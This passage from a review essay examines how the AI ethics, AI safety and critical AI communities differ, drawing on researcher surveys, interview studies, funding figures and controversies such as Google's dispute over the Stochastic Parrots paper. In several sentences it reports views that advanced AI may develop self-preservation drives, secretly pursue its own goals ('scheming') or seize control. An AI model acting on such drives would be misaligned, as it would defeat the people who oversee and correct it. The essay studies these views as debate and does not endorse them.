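- People who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so activists can't be responsible for the result.
- Governments have to act on guesses about the future in any case, and the guesses of informed people are better than most.

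Grace also argues that the UCL survey has weaker methods. Its response rate was 4%, and the team excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires. The team also reported no attempt to reduce or measure the bias that arises when people with certain opinions are less likely to reply.

Comparing the reported response rates is a little unfair, because the 15% for AI Impacts counts everyone who answered anything, while the 4% for UCL counts only the responses that the team analysed. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6% for the UCL survey, which counts everyone who started. Counting only people who reached the end, the rates are about 14% for AI Impacts and 5% for UCL. The AI Impacts rate is still higher, but by a factor of less than three rather than nearly four. In both surveys, the great majority of the people contacted did not take part.

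The point about people who had barely considered the subject is a good reply to the charge of activism, but someone who has never thought about a question may answer 5% simply to mean "unlikely". Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated AI risk as nearly a million times lower when the question came with examples of rare events. Grace replies that a person who meant one in a million would have typed 0% or 1%. That is plausible, though it assumes people think about small percentages with some care. AI Impacts also admits that it isn't clear how much of the 5% is about literal extinction, since the questions include severe disempowerment.

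The UCL team is right that 5% does not measure the risk, but the AI Impacts survey shows that many ordinary AI researchers take the possibility seriously. The UCL question, which asked about one worry, could not have shown this, but it is a better guide to what researchers think about without prompting.

Neither team is neutral, and each asked the question that its own community considers important. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on existential risk, funded the AI Impacts survey. The UCL team works in science and technology studies, one of the fields where critical AI research is done. According to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), their survey was part of a publicly funded project on public voices in AI, and their paper ends by urging policymakers to work on present risks instead of speculating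 about future ones.

### A "tool" view and an "agent" view

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, investigated which beliefs lie behind the disagreement. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS machine learning conference. The 111 who responded (10%) rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale.

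Among the respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, so the 77% figure is a weaker endorsement than it sounds. Forty-two percent agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about.

Field describes two worldviews. On the "tool" view, future AI systems will have no goals of their own, people can always switch them off, and warnings about them are overblown. On the "agent" view, advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and researchers should worry about catastrophe. People who held one of the beliefs in a worldview tended to hold the others.

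This shows that the beliefs are related, but not that the people form two groups, because the beliefs would be correlated in the same way if opinions varied smoothly from one extreme to the other. The spread of the answers rules out a field split between two extremes. On whether future AIs will be tools without their own goals, the average answer was almost exactly in the middle of the scale, with a standard deviation of 1.07. An even split between "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" would give a standard deviation of 2, and with 1.07, at most about 29% of respondents can have chosen one of those two answers. The field could still contain two moderate camps, or it could be the continuum that Bristow and colleagues would expect.

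Field also found that the least concerned respondents knew least about AI safety. Across the whole sample, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Field concludes that the safety community should explain its basic ideas better. That might help, but the concern may have come first, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field tested familiarity with concepts from safety and machine learning but not from AI ethics, so the survey can't show whether safety researchers have a similar gap in their knowledge of AI ethics.

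The comparison between professions is the part that bears most directly on the communities. These are average scores, where 1 means strong disagreement and 5 strong agreement:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
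| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Field puts safety researchers at 9.3% of the sample, which would be about ten people. The averages may come from only seven, because the safety group's scores on all nine statements are multiples of one-seventh, rounded to two decimals. Most of the safety researchers came through a single fellowship in Cambridge to which Field also belonged. Even with seven people, chance is unlikely to explain the wide gaps on overstated risk and on turning AIs off, but it could easily explain the gap on whether technical researchers should be concerned.

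### Do AI researchers see ethics and safety as rivals?

Most surveys of AI researchers suggest that they don't treat ethics and safety as competing priorities. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 authors from two machine learning conferences in September and October 2019, with a response rate of 17%. Respondents rated the importance of managing various problems with AI, and their top five included both preventing bias in criminal justice and preventing failures of critical AI systems. Of the respondents, 68% wanted AI safety research to have more priority.

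By 2023 the figure in the AI Impacts survey was 70%. The survey also included a small experiment relevant to Harding and Kirk-Giannini's wide definition of safety. Half of the respondents saw a description of AI safety research that listed work on bias among its examples, and the other half saw one without it. This made no difference to the results. Ordinary AI researchers seem to support safety research whether or not it covers bias, although people in the two fields may care much more about the label.

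Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of 1,013 American AI experts conducted from August to October 2024. Of these experts, 55% were extremely or very concerned about biased decisions by AI, and 70% about people getting inaccurate information from it. More than half (56%) worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Still, 47% were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life, while 15% were more concerned than excited.

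Many AI researchers have both high hopes and serious worries about AI. *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022) surveyed 2,352 AI authors at American institutions in March and April 2022, with a response rate of 8%. O'Donovan and colleagues summarise a later article by Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard, which grouped the respondents by how they saw AI's risks and benefits. The largest group, 40.9%, expected both to be high, compared with only 21.2% of the public.

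Researchers are more doubtful that current approaches will lead to AGI. In a survey of 475 AAAI members, which O'Donovan and colleagues also summarise, 76% thought that scaling up these approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it. The survey also found that 77% would prioritise designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. Ethics and safety researchers could both support that priority, and critical scholars would at least welcome the doubts about AGI.

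### The people nobody has sampled

None of these surveys can show what the three communities believe, because none of them recruited members of all three and compared their answers. This is where each one looked for respondents, and which communities it can pick out:

| Survey | Source of respondents | Communities it can pick out |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Two machine learning conferences | None |
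| Bao | AI articles by authors at American institutions | Ethics |
| Grace and colleagues | Five AI conferences and one journal | None |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | AI papers on a preprint server | None |
| Pew Research Center | 21 conferences, including some on policy, social science and ethics | None in its main results |
| Field | Mostly one machine learning conference | Safety, with about ten people or fewer |

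Margaret Mitchell, then chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that AI Impacts had left out FAccT and AIES, which Mitchell called the top venues for AI and ethics. Zhang and colleagues had already suggested that future surveys include AI ethics experts and social scientists.

Bao's sample is potentially the most useful for studying ethics researchers. About 16% of respondents (some 376 people) said they worked on the ethics and societal impacts of AI, enough to compare them with everyone else. But the list of subfields didn't include safety, so a safety researcher would have had to choose machine learning or "other". Bao's analysis also left out respondents from the arts and humanities, where many critical AI scholars work.

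The samples are also mostly male, which probably makes concern about bias look rarer. In the UCL survey, where 81% of respondents were men, 8% of women and 4% of men named bias as their greatest worry. With equal numbers of men and women, the total would have been about 6%, nearly twice the share who named existential risk.

Recruitment can change the results far more than that. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a survey of people who chose to attend an event about AI at Harvard. Before the event, their median answer to a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey was about 50%, ten times the median among AI researchers. The wording differed slightly and AI had advanced in the meantime, but the main reason for the gap is probably that worried people are more likely to attend. A survey that recruited safety researchers through safety events, or critical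 scholars through protest letters, would have the same problem.

The surveys are also dated. Pew's survey, the most recent of the large ones with published results, closed in October 2024. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but a year later it was still describing the results as "coming soon". Opinions can change quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for machines surpassing people at every task moved 13 years closer. The survey by Bo and colleagues comes closest to a recent survey of the communities themselves, but it is too small to compare them reliably.

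A proper comparison of the communities would not be very expensive. To reliably detect a difference between 50% agreement in one community and 65% in another, a survey would need about 170 people from each. At a response rate of 10%, it would have to contact about 1,700 people per community. The papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected would probably supply enough authors for ethics and safety, but someone would have to compile a list for critical AI from books and humanities journals. Ideally, the survey would ask everyone for both a probability of extinction and a greatest worry, since neither question can replace the other.

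## Interviews and fieldwork on how boundaries are drawn

Surveys can show what researchers believe, but learning how someone gains credibility in a field requires observing a community at work or interviewing its members at length. The main study of this kind is *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into a single epistemic community that sustains itself through "mutually reinforcing community-building and knowledge production practices".

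### Where AI safety finds and certifies its members

Ahmed and colleagues observed what the community does at four sites: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Each can bring people in and helps settle which claims the community treats as knowledge. Ahmed also presented the four sites in a talk at Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre.

The study opens with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums and chooses a career in reducing AI risk. The student ends up building language models at a company and reading forum posts about safety in their spare time. Forum members vet people as well as ideas. Transformer reports that a job in alignment is not enough to join the AI Alignment Forum, an offshoot of LessWrong, and that authors must first gain "significant trust" from existing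 members, for instance by posting a lot of good work on LessWrong.

Some members also treat recruiting itself as a way to do good. *Now what? Why field builders need more skin in the game*, a LessWrong post, describes a "classic EA pyramid scheme argument" that people multiply their own impact by bringing similar people into the field. According to the post, recruiting does help, but if everyone did it, nobody would be left to do the research.

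Forecasts express judgements about the future as dates or probabilities, which are easy to quote. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, a podcast interview with Ahmed and three other critics, Hendrix (2024) recalls that Senator Chuck Schumer asked everyone at a forum on AI for their probability of doom. Forecasts also affect how people publish. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects AGI to take off within two years may feel there is no time to write. A forecast can therefore lead people to skip the peer review that might have challenged it.

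Most fields rely on papers to certify claims, but in AI safety much of the checking happens among acquaintances. The publication Transformer quotes researchers who fear that work on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, will repeat the mistakes that ape-language researchers made 50 years ago. They fear this partly because a small, overlapping group of authors writes most of the papers.

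Prize competitions are probably the most open of the four sites, since an outsider can in principle enter without knowing anyone in the community. But the sponsor chooses the question and the judges decide what counts as a good answer, so a winner has learned to argue in the community's terms.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) accepts the finding that the safety community relies heavily on trust and reputation. In response, it proposes a code that would require researchers to share their materials publicly so that outsiders can challenge their claims.

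The study is weaker as evidence that AI safety is unusual. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to explore parallel communities in depth, and many academic fields have prizes, career advice and a circle of people who all know one another. The boundary also depends on who draws it. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) applied the same concept, an epistemic community, to AI researchers in general and listed ethics and safety together among their policy projects. Ahmed is not a neutral observer, having told Hendrix that policymakers who attend to speculative risks have less time for problems with solutions they could test.

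### The debate about insularity

People inside AI safety make many of the same complaints. Transformer describes how closely the field's institutions overlap. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, and it has hired people from the effective altruist funders and career advisers who helped build the field. Its founder and several of its researchers came from the companies whose models it tests. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for a new team, explained that recruiting acquaintances is appealing because a stranger needs vetting, and with someone you know "it's just so much easier".

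There are decent reasons for this closeness. The field worked almost alone for nearly a decade, so the people who understood the subject tended to know each other. Peer review in computer science also works poorly, and some overworked reviewers have ChatGPT do their reviews.

Academics and the alignment community distrust each other. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared academics' wariness of the alignment community to the suspicion people feel towards someone trying to convert them to a religion. In the interviews by Bo and colleagues, a technical researcher suspected that safety people are prejudiced in turn, because they think much of the good research has come from outside traditional academia.

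A reader replying on Transformer agreed that the AI safety field is insular and added that this has made it bad at talking to the public. According to the reader, the field's appeals rely on calculations about billions of future lives and include few human stories. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* similarly argues that the community warned about AI before it had built a broad coalition.

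Insularity makes it harder to notice errors that everyone in the circle shares, though it does not make a finding false. The obvious check is for people outside the circle to repeat the field's main experiments. Transformer's primary funder is Coefficient Giving, the best-known donor to AI safety. The donor evidently tolerates criticism, but much of the debate about insularity is taking place inside the circle.

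### How much safety experts disagree

*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) describes 17 interviews with AI safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven of the experts accepted, to some degree, the scenario in which a misaligned AI seizes control, and two explicitly rejected it. Outsiders often assume that the whole field fears this scenario.

Alex Turner argued that language models usually understand what people want from them, so if an AI ever takes over, it will be because a human asked it to. Nora Belrose put the chance of a takeover at about 1% and the chance of a permanent and extreme concentration of wealth and power at about 5%. The second risk is closer to what a critical AI scholar would worry about. Gillian Hadfield feared that AI systems unable to follow social and legal rules would destroy people's trust in banking and the law. The experts also disagreed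 about policy. Three wanted to slow AI development in some way, and three thought campaigning for a pause was a mistake.

McLean also asked what the safety community had got wrong. Nine people complained of too much abstract theory and eight of insularity. Two of those eight were referring to the community's relationship with AI ethics. They said many safety researchers had dismissed racism, sexism and concentrated power because extinction would be "infinitely more important". Adam Gleave, the founder of the safety organisation FAR.AI, thought the two fields shared many technical problems, since stopping a language model from saying toxic things was a good test of whether anyone could align it.

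Other complaints were about loyalty. Four people said that members defer too much to a few leading thinkers. Five thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind exist, although all three were founded partly out of concern about safety. Daniel Filan said that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong".

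Holly Elmore suspected that the insularity was deliberate, because rationalists wanted to work only with people who saw things their way. She founded the American branch of PauseAI, which relies on public protest, so she has an interest in a more open movement. Her suspicion may still be right, but no other interviewee clearly confirmed it.

Samples like this can show that a view exists, but they are poor evidence of how common it is. If 10% of a community held an opinion, a random sample of 17 members would have an 83% chance of including at least one person who held it. But even if the sample were random, finding a view in eight of 17 people would be compatible with anything from about 23% to 72% of the field holding it.

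McLean chose interviewees partly for their variety of opinion, which would make the field look more divided than it is, but they all took existential risk at least somewhat seriously, which would have the opposite effect. Many of them criticised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), but nobody from MIRI was available to interview. The questions also changed along the way, so people who never mentioned insularity may still agree with the eight who did. FAR.AI published the results and Gleave commented on a draft, so the study was not independent of the field it describes.

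### Which ethics work counts

On the ethics side, *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (Widder, 2024) draws on 75 interviews conducted with technologists between early 2021 and late 2023. Most worked at companies, and the rest included open-source developers, academics and a few activists who questioned the use of technology in policing and prisons. Fifty-seven were men. Widder recruited participants through targeted invitations and referrals, and adapted the questions to each person.

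Widder often asked which tasks people found exciting and which they considered a chore. The most common chore was the paperwork for releasing a new system, including its ethics questionnaire. One machine learning engineer, the only woman on her team, worked out how to complete the release steps for one product and then had to do them for every later product.

Ethics work gained status when it looked like engineering. One of Widder's examples is *model cards*, short standard documents that describe a model and its performance, which people compare to nutrition labels. Another is the Gender Shades project, which measured how facial analysis errors varied by gender and skin type. Its results were cited before the US Congress. Interviewees who raised concerns based on their own experience had much less success. Widder concludes that engineering-style work may make ethics as a whole more respectable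 while further marginalizing concerns based on personal experience.

This seems partly right. Only measurement can show whether a system fails more often on dark-skinned women. But somebody has to think of measuring that, and the people the system fails are likely to think of it first. A company that ignores them until they bring statistics will find some of its problems late.

Widder's evidence is stronger on engineers than on ethics researchers, because most of the interviewees build AI systems and many did not want to do ethics work. Some described concerns that their employers had ignored, and these interviewees may have been more frustrated than their colleagues.

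Bo and colleagues found a milder version of the same ranking across ethics and safety. Their survey respondents rated how useful different methods would be for studying four AI risks. Some methods involve people, such as testing a safeguard with users, and others don't, such as building an automated benchmark. For a serious present-day risk, sociotechnical researchers rated the methods involving people 0.74 points higher than the others, while technical researchers rated them 0.42 points higher. For a serious future risk, such as extinction, the same statistical model implies gaps of 0.41 points for sociotechnical researchers and 0.09 for technical ones.

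Technical researchers see almost no advantage in using studies of people to address the dangers that most concern the safety community, though they don't reject such studies. In the interviews, one technical researcher suspected that qualitative evidence might be easier to manipulate than numbers, while a sociotechnical researcher argued that you can learn a lot by asking ten people careful questions. Technical researchers also reported the least collaboration across disciplines. The 17 interviewees had volunteered for a follow-up and were probably more favorable to studies of people than most researchers, so resistance may be stronger in the wider field than it was in the interviews.

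### Different meanings of "fair"

AI ethics also has boundaries between its disciplines. A computer scientist may define "fair" with a formula that a lawyer or philosopher would not accept. A common response is that everyone should agree on definitions before starting work, as Tim Gardam of the Nuffield Foundation argued in a 2019 speech.

In *Making problems*, Moats, Holtrop and colleagues (2025) reflect on their own attempt to map AI ethics using publication data, focus groups and textual analysis. The team included sociologists, a legal scholar, a philosopher and computer scientists. They say that disagreements improved the project when they stated the problem, decided what to include, analysed the material and presented the results. They also warn that friction doesn't affect everyone equally, so a team that encourages it has to look after the people involved.

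This evidence is limited, because Moats and colleagues are judging their own project and can't compare it with a team that settled its definitions first. Still, their account suggests that a shared vocabulary has drawbacks as well as benefits. They doubt that AI ethics has enough of a common language to be a "trading zone", the term that researchers mapping co-authorship used for AI safety. AI safety has more of a common language, but two of McLean's interviewees complained that phrases such as "x-risk" and "p(doom)" put newcomers off.

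### Critical AI has studied others more than itself

There is no well-known interview study or ethnography of critical AI as a community. Widder's interviews come closest because they included a small group of activists, but Widder did not analyse them as members of a field.

The available evidence is testimony. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf edited the special issue of the journal *First Monday* in which Ahmed and colleagues published their study. They told Hendrix that they had gathered papers about power in AI that were struggling to get published elsewhere. According to Metcalf, earlier reviewers had told the authors not to name power, or had found their papers too negative about the community. If he is right, venues at the edge of computer science act as a boundary against critical work.

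Researchers seldom agree with the reviewers who reject their papers, and nobody seems to have compared acceptance rates. Widder's paper, which has "power" in its title and draws on Black feminist theory, appeared at FAccT the same year. Burrell thought "AI ethics community" might be the right label for the people involved, so even the editors did not draw a firm line between the two.

Critical scholars have described the habits of safety researchers and engineers in some detail, but no one has done the same for critical scholars, who presumably also have their own funders, jargon and ways of deciding whom to trust.

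### Money as a boundary

Philanthropists paid for much of AI safety's growth. Transformer reported in late 2025 that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on "navigating transformative AI". Governments have since become important funders too. Britain has provided about $159 million through its AI Security Institute and $74 million through ARIA, a research funding agency. Canada has provided about $36.5 million, the US National Science Foundation $20 million and Australia $19.7 million, bringing the total to about $309 million. The periods differ, so these figures can't show whether governments now outspend philanthropists, but the field depends much less on a single donor than it used to.

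Comparable funding totals for AI ethics and critical AI are hard to find. Companies fund ethics research and helped pay for the first FAccT conference, but nobody seems to have added up what they spend. One of Bo and colleagues' interviewees said that "the safety groups have money and presence" even at IASEAI, which is supposed to unite the fields.

Critics of AI safety say that its donors are buying influence. Metcalf told Hendrix that effective altruist and longtermist non-profits spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress, and asked how many other views this crowds out. Ahmed noticed that some computer science professors had treated money from the cryptocurrency magnate Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund like any other grant, without asking about the ideological project behind it. This may be less worrying than it sounds, since professors who didn't notice the donor's ideology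 may not have absorbed much of it. In *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026) make the broader charge that the people who fund and develop AI are trying to sustain networks of power and wealth.

Safety researchers seem to say less about who funds AI ethics. The complaints about money that McLean collected are mainly about their own community. Three interviewees thought it was too close to the big AI companies, whose employees may want their firm to win the race and may be contractually barred from criticising it, in some cases for life. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed research before publication, mostly with the company's image in mind. Ethics and critical scholars have long made similar complaints about corporate ethics programmes, so AI companies are the one funder that people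 in all three communities distrust.

Funding also affects which evidence exists. One of Bo and colleagues' interviewees lost a grant and had to abandon a study of how people interact with AI, which would have cost an estimated $300,000. Another estimated that computational work costs under $1,000 per paper. With costs this far apart, a cut in funding pushes researchers towards benchmarks even if they would rather study people.

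### Comparing the boundaries

The studies addressed different questions, so they can show what kinds of boundaries each community has, but not which community's boundaries are strongest. The entries for critical AI are the least certain.

| Boundary | AI safety | AI ethics | Critical AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venues | Forums, preprints, company reports, some conferences | FAccT and AIES | Books, humanities journals, special issues |
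| Evidence that earns respect | Experiments, forecasts, the judgement of trusted peers | Measured disparities, more than personal experience | History, sociology and analysis of power |
| Vocabulary | Compact jargon that newcomers must learn | Shared words with different meanings | Terms that name power and ideology |
| Ways in | Campus groups, training programmes, personal contacts | Academic posts and company ethics roles | Academic posts and activism |

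Vocabulary is probably the easiest of these to challenge from outside. In a speech in London on the first day of the Bletchley summit, Vice President Kamala Harris asked whether explicit deepfakes from an abusive partner are not "existential" for the woman they threaten. Wang reads this as a demand to know whose safety is at stake. Sharing a community's concern doesn't make someone a member, either. In *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), AlgorithmWatch says it takes long-term risks seriously but finds weaknesses in both longtermism and effective altruism.

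Career paths are harder to challenge, and some people get by through hiding their affiliations or interests. Ahmed told Hendrix that forum users sometimes suggest not mentioning a project's links to effective altruism, and contrasted this with the disclosures that other fields expect when an industry pays for research. A woman in a theoretical AI group told Bo and colleagues that she avoids studies with human subjects because her own colleagues would dismiss them as "'woman' research". A PhD student whose adviser wants to beat benchmarks and achieve AGI plans to "shoehorn in" social questions while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. If this works, a study that sorts papers by their abstracts will misclassify the student as a technical researcher with no interest in the other community's questions.

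## Studies of public controversies over AI

*Controversy studies* examine public disputes to see who takes part, what they contest and how they frame the issue. People who usually keep their affiliations quiet may have to take sides in such disputes. The approach comes from science and technology studies, a field that examines research and engineering as social activities. A researcher picks a dispute, gathers what the participants wrote, and records who answered or supported whom. Stanusch and Rogers (2026) explain in *How AI is imagined by industry during the Sam Altman controversy* that the researcher tries to interfere as little as possible, so that the participants define the dispute in their own words.

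Disputes are informative because positions are easy to state. A company can publish ethical principles and employ critics with little difficulty until one of them criticises an important product. Then its managers have to take sides, and so do the critic's colleagues, funders and political allies. The drawback of studying disputes is that they are unusual and attract people who enjoy quarrelling, while people who work together quietly leave few records.

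### The Shaping AI project in Britain

The Shaping AI project, with research teams in Britain, France, Germany and Canada, studied the AI disputes of 2012 to 2022. The British team, led by the sociologist Noortje Marres at the University of Warwick, presented its provisional results in *Shifting AI controversies* (2023).

In autumn 2021 the team asked British experts on AI and society to name the most important controversies of the previous ten years, including overlooked ones. It defined "expert" broadly to include activists, policymakers and artists as well as scientists. Facial recognition came up most often. Corporate research culture, data and biased models were also prominent, and the controversies named included a person, Timnit Gebru. Respondents complained of exploited workers and of companies taking data without consent. They were already worried about large language models, a year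 before the release of ChatGPT.

Many of these complaints were about how companies build AI as well as where people use it. Marres and colleagues developed this point in *AI as super-controversy* (2024). A *super-controversy* is, roughly, a dispute that ties many smaller ones together. For example, arguments about hospital records and about risk scores in court both lead to the question of who controls the data and software that public bodies depend on.

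The pattern is probably partly due to who answered. Nearly everything on the list is a typical concern of AI ethics or critical AI, and Shaping AI does not report human extinction among the problems respondents raised. If the team had consulted AI safety researchers, it might have found a different super-controversy, in which every dispute is ultimately about whether people can control AI.

### From six disputes to a workshop

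The team then chose six disputes for closer study, according to Marres (2025), in *Mapping English-Language AI Research Controversies on Twitter, 2022*:

- COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending for American courts, which the news organisation ProPublica accused of racial bias in 2016;
- facial recognition;
- "Gaydar", a 2017 study which reported that neural networks could detect sexual orientation from photographs better than people could;
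- the sharing of NHS patient data with Google DeepMind;
- "Stochastic Parrots", about the dangers of large language models;
- deep learning as a solution for AI, about whether neural networks can lead to artificial general intelligence.

The team preferred topics for which respondents had mentioned many research publications, which favours disputes that academics write about. It collected Twitter data on all six topics, but the 2023 report analyses only five. Facial recognition, the experts' most frequent answer, is not treated as a separate case.

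For each dispute, the team searched Twitter for distinctive phrases, such as "compas propublica", or for links to the contested paper. They downloaded the conversations around the matching tweets and selected the relevant ones by hand. For each conversation, they measured *depth*, the length of the longest reply chain, and *width*, the largest number of threads branching from the first tweet. They read depth as a sign of specialist debate and width as a sign of broad participation. This is reasonable on average, although two people can produce a very long chain by themselves.

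To find out who was taking part, the team drew a random sample of 1,000 users per dispute and had a language model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, classify them from their profile descriptions. The instructions, given in Shaping AI's *Twitter analysis of selected AI controversies* (2023), told the model to choose one category for each user from a list that included "scientist", "research", "engineer", "industry", "tech industry", "activism" and "hybrid". Several of these overlap, and the model received no examples labelled by people. The categories also describe jobs rather than opinions, so they can show that engineers joined a dispute but not which side they took.

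*The Shape-Shifter* (Gobbo, Marres and colleagues, 2026) describes a meeting in London on 10 March 2023, where about 35 of the experts judged the five disputes. The participants came from organisations including Amnesty, the government's Office for AI, AstraZeneca and the Serpentine Galleries. Each group of five to seven people received a dossier on one dispute and rated it on five scales by cutting strips of cardboard to length and stacking them on a nail. The scales covered how serious the issue was, who took part, whether it was local or global, how many people held power over it, and how easy it was to solve. Each group then agreed on a joint rating and used plasticine to model a better version of the dispute.

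These are the Twitter results beside some of the groups' joint ratings:

| Dispute | Prominent on Twitter | Twitter conversations | Who takes part, according to the workshop | Ease of solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Media, activism | Widest | Experts and policymakers | Easy and hard |
| NHS and DeepMind | Activism, professions | Wide and deep | Experts and publics | Easy and hard |
| "Gaydar" | Research, activism | Deep and wide | Experts and everybody | Hard |
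| Deep learning | Tech industry, research | Wide and deep | Experts | Mostly easy |
| Stochastic Parrots | Tech industry, research | Deepest | Experts | Hard |

The double answers are often the most interesting. The NHS group thought the original problem was easy to solve because the hospital only had to follow existing rules on sharing data, but that the larger problem of companies profiting from public data was hard. The COMPAS group noted that a technician might see the bias as something to fix by adjusting the model, when the program had absorbed the inequalities of a society with a very large prison population. Here the dispute over technical and institutional causes appears within a single case.

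All five groups agreed that a few actors held the power, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they did not reach that view independently. The participants had answered the earlier consultation, where corporate control was already a common complaint, and they heard the team's provisional findings before starting the exercise. Power was also one of the five things they had to rate. The agreement does show that the diagnosis made sense to a varied group of people.

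### The Stochastic Parrots dispute

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* asked whether language models could be too big. Its authors were Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major of the University of Washington, and Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who together led Google's Ethical AI team. Mitchell appears on it as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". The paper makes four main arguments:

- Training large models uses a great deal of energy and money, and the people who suffer most from climate change are unlikely to be the ones who benefit.
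- A huge collection of text is not necessarily a diverse one. Young men and people in rich countries write much of the internet, and a collection can grow too large for anyone to document what is in it.
- A language model strings words together according to how they tend to combine, without any reference to meaning. Readers supply the meaning themselves and may trust the text too much.
- The race for size draws researchers away from other approaches.

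The paper recommends that developers weigh these costs before they start, and that they choose and document their data carefully. The third argument, which gave the paper its title, is the hardest to reconcile with what models can do today, but the other three don't depend on it.

In November 2020 Google managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees from it. Gebru asked for an explanation, set conditions for staying, and criticised the company's record on diversity in an email to colleagues. On 2 December Google told Gebru it accepted her resignation. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI research, wrote that the paper ignored too much relevant work, including research on making models more efficient and less biased. In January 2021 Google locked Mitchell out of its systems, and in February it fired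 her, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. Mitchell had reportedly been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. The paper appeared at FAccT in March.

About 2,700 Google employees and more than 4,000 outside supporters signed a letter protesting Gebru's removal. FAccT suspended Google's sponsorship, and members of Congress wrote to the company for an explanation. The other side consisted mainly of Google's own managers, who until then had employed and sponsored the ethics team. Opinions on the paper did not always match opinions on the removal. Yoav Goldberg, who studies language processing, endorsed most of the paper but thought it had the wrong target, since many of its complaints applied to language models of any size.

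The dispute was between Google and researchers it had hired to examine its products, and many of the company's engineers sided with the researchers. Neither side represented the AI safety community. Google's stated objections concerned the quality of the research, and people could take a side without having a view on whether AI might cause human extinction. Before the dispute, Google's published principles and well-regarded ethics team would have suggested a partnership between the company and its ethics researchers. Understandably, people who watched that partnership break up later distrusted safety research done inside AI companies too.

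The Twitter results suggest that the public argument soon moved away from language models. Shaping AI lists three main topics: corporate research culture, women in technology and environmental impact. Only environmental impact is one of the paper's own arguments. The "tech industry" was among the most prominent groups of participants, but this category would include a manager defending Google and an engineer who had signed the protest letter. The conversations were deeper than in the other four disputes, which is consistent with an argument among people who knew the subject and often knew each other.

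The workshop group thought the dispute had done the most to expose structural problems in AI, such as the environmental cost of large models and the marginalisation of women in research. It also noted that governments and regulators had taken little part. The group suspected that the dispute had made big technology companies less willing to support ethics research. That is plausible, but the workshop had no data on corporate research budgets, and companies had other reasons to cut them.

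### Germany, France, Canada and Sweden

In most countries, the main public argument about AI seems to be between its promoters and its sceptics. In *Defining artificial intelligence as a policy problem*, Lemke, Trein and Varone analysed 6,421 statements from German parliamentary debates, government consultations and quality newspapers. Most of the politicians, officials, scientists and interest groups treated AI as a matter of technology and innovation policy. Consumer protection, labour and education received much less attention.

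Canadian journalists seem to have played down the controversy over AI. In *Freezing out*, Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge (2023) asked why mainstream coverage stresses AI's economic promise when research and policy debates contain much more conflict. They call the process "freezing out" and describe AI in the established media as a "cold controversy".

*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that Swedish opinion pieces emphasized short-term risks more after ChatGPT's release, and that academics led the debate more than politicians did. Long-term risks were seldom prominent. The study describes the Swedish debate as more nuanced than the Canadian one, but this comparison is shaky because the Swedish study examined opinion pieces, where disagreement is expected, whereas the Canadian study looked at general news.

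The project's four teams also compared their countries directly. In *A tale of two controversies*, Poletti, Marres and colleagues (2026) combined expert consultations held between 2021 and 2023 and found a shift from "deep" to "wide" controversies. Deep controversies concern a particular system in a particular setting, such as image recognition in a workplace, and involve organised groups with a definite stake. Wide controversies concern generative AI such as ChatGPT and cover many topics in little depth. Poletti and colleagues think this shift makes it harder to hold anyone to account, because a general public has replaced an affected community.

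The shift from controversies about particular systems to controversies about "AI" in general may have helped bring the ethics and safety communities into conflict. Safety researchers had no special reason to comment on a dispute about COMPAS, but when the subject is AI in general, researchers concerned with different harms compete for the same press coverage.

### Criticism from within the field

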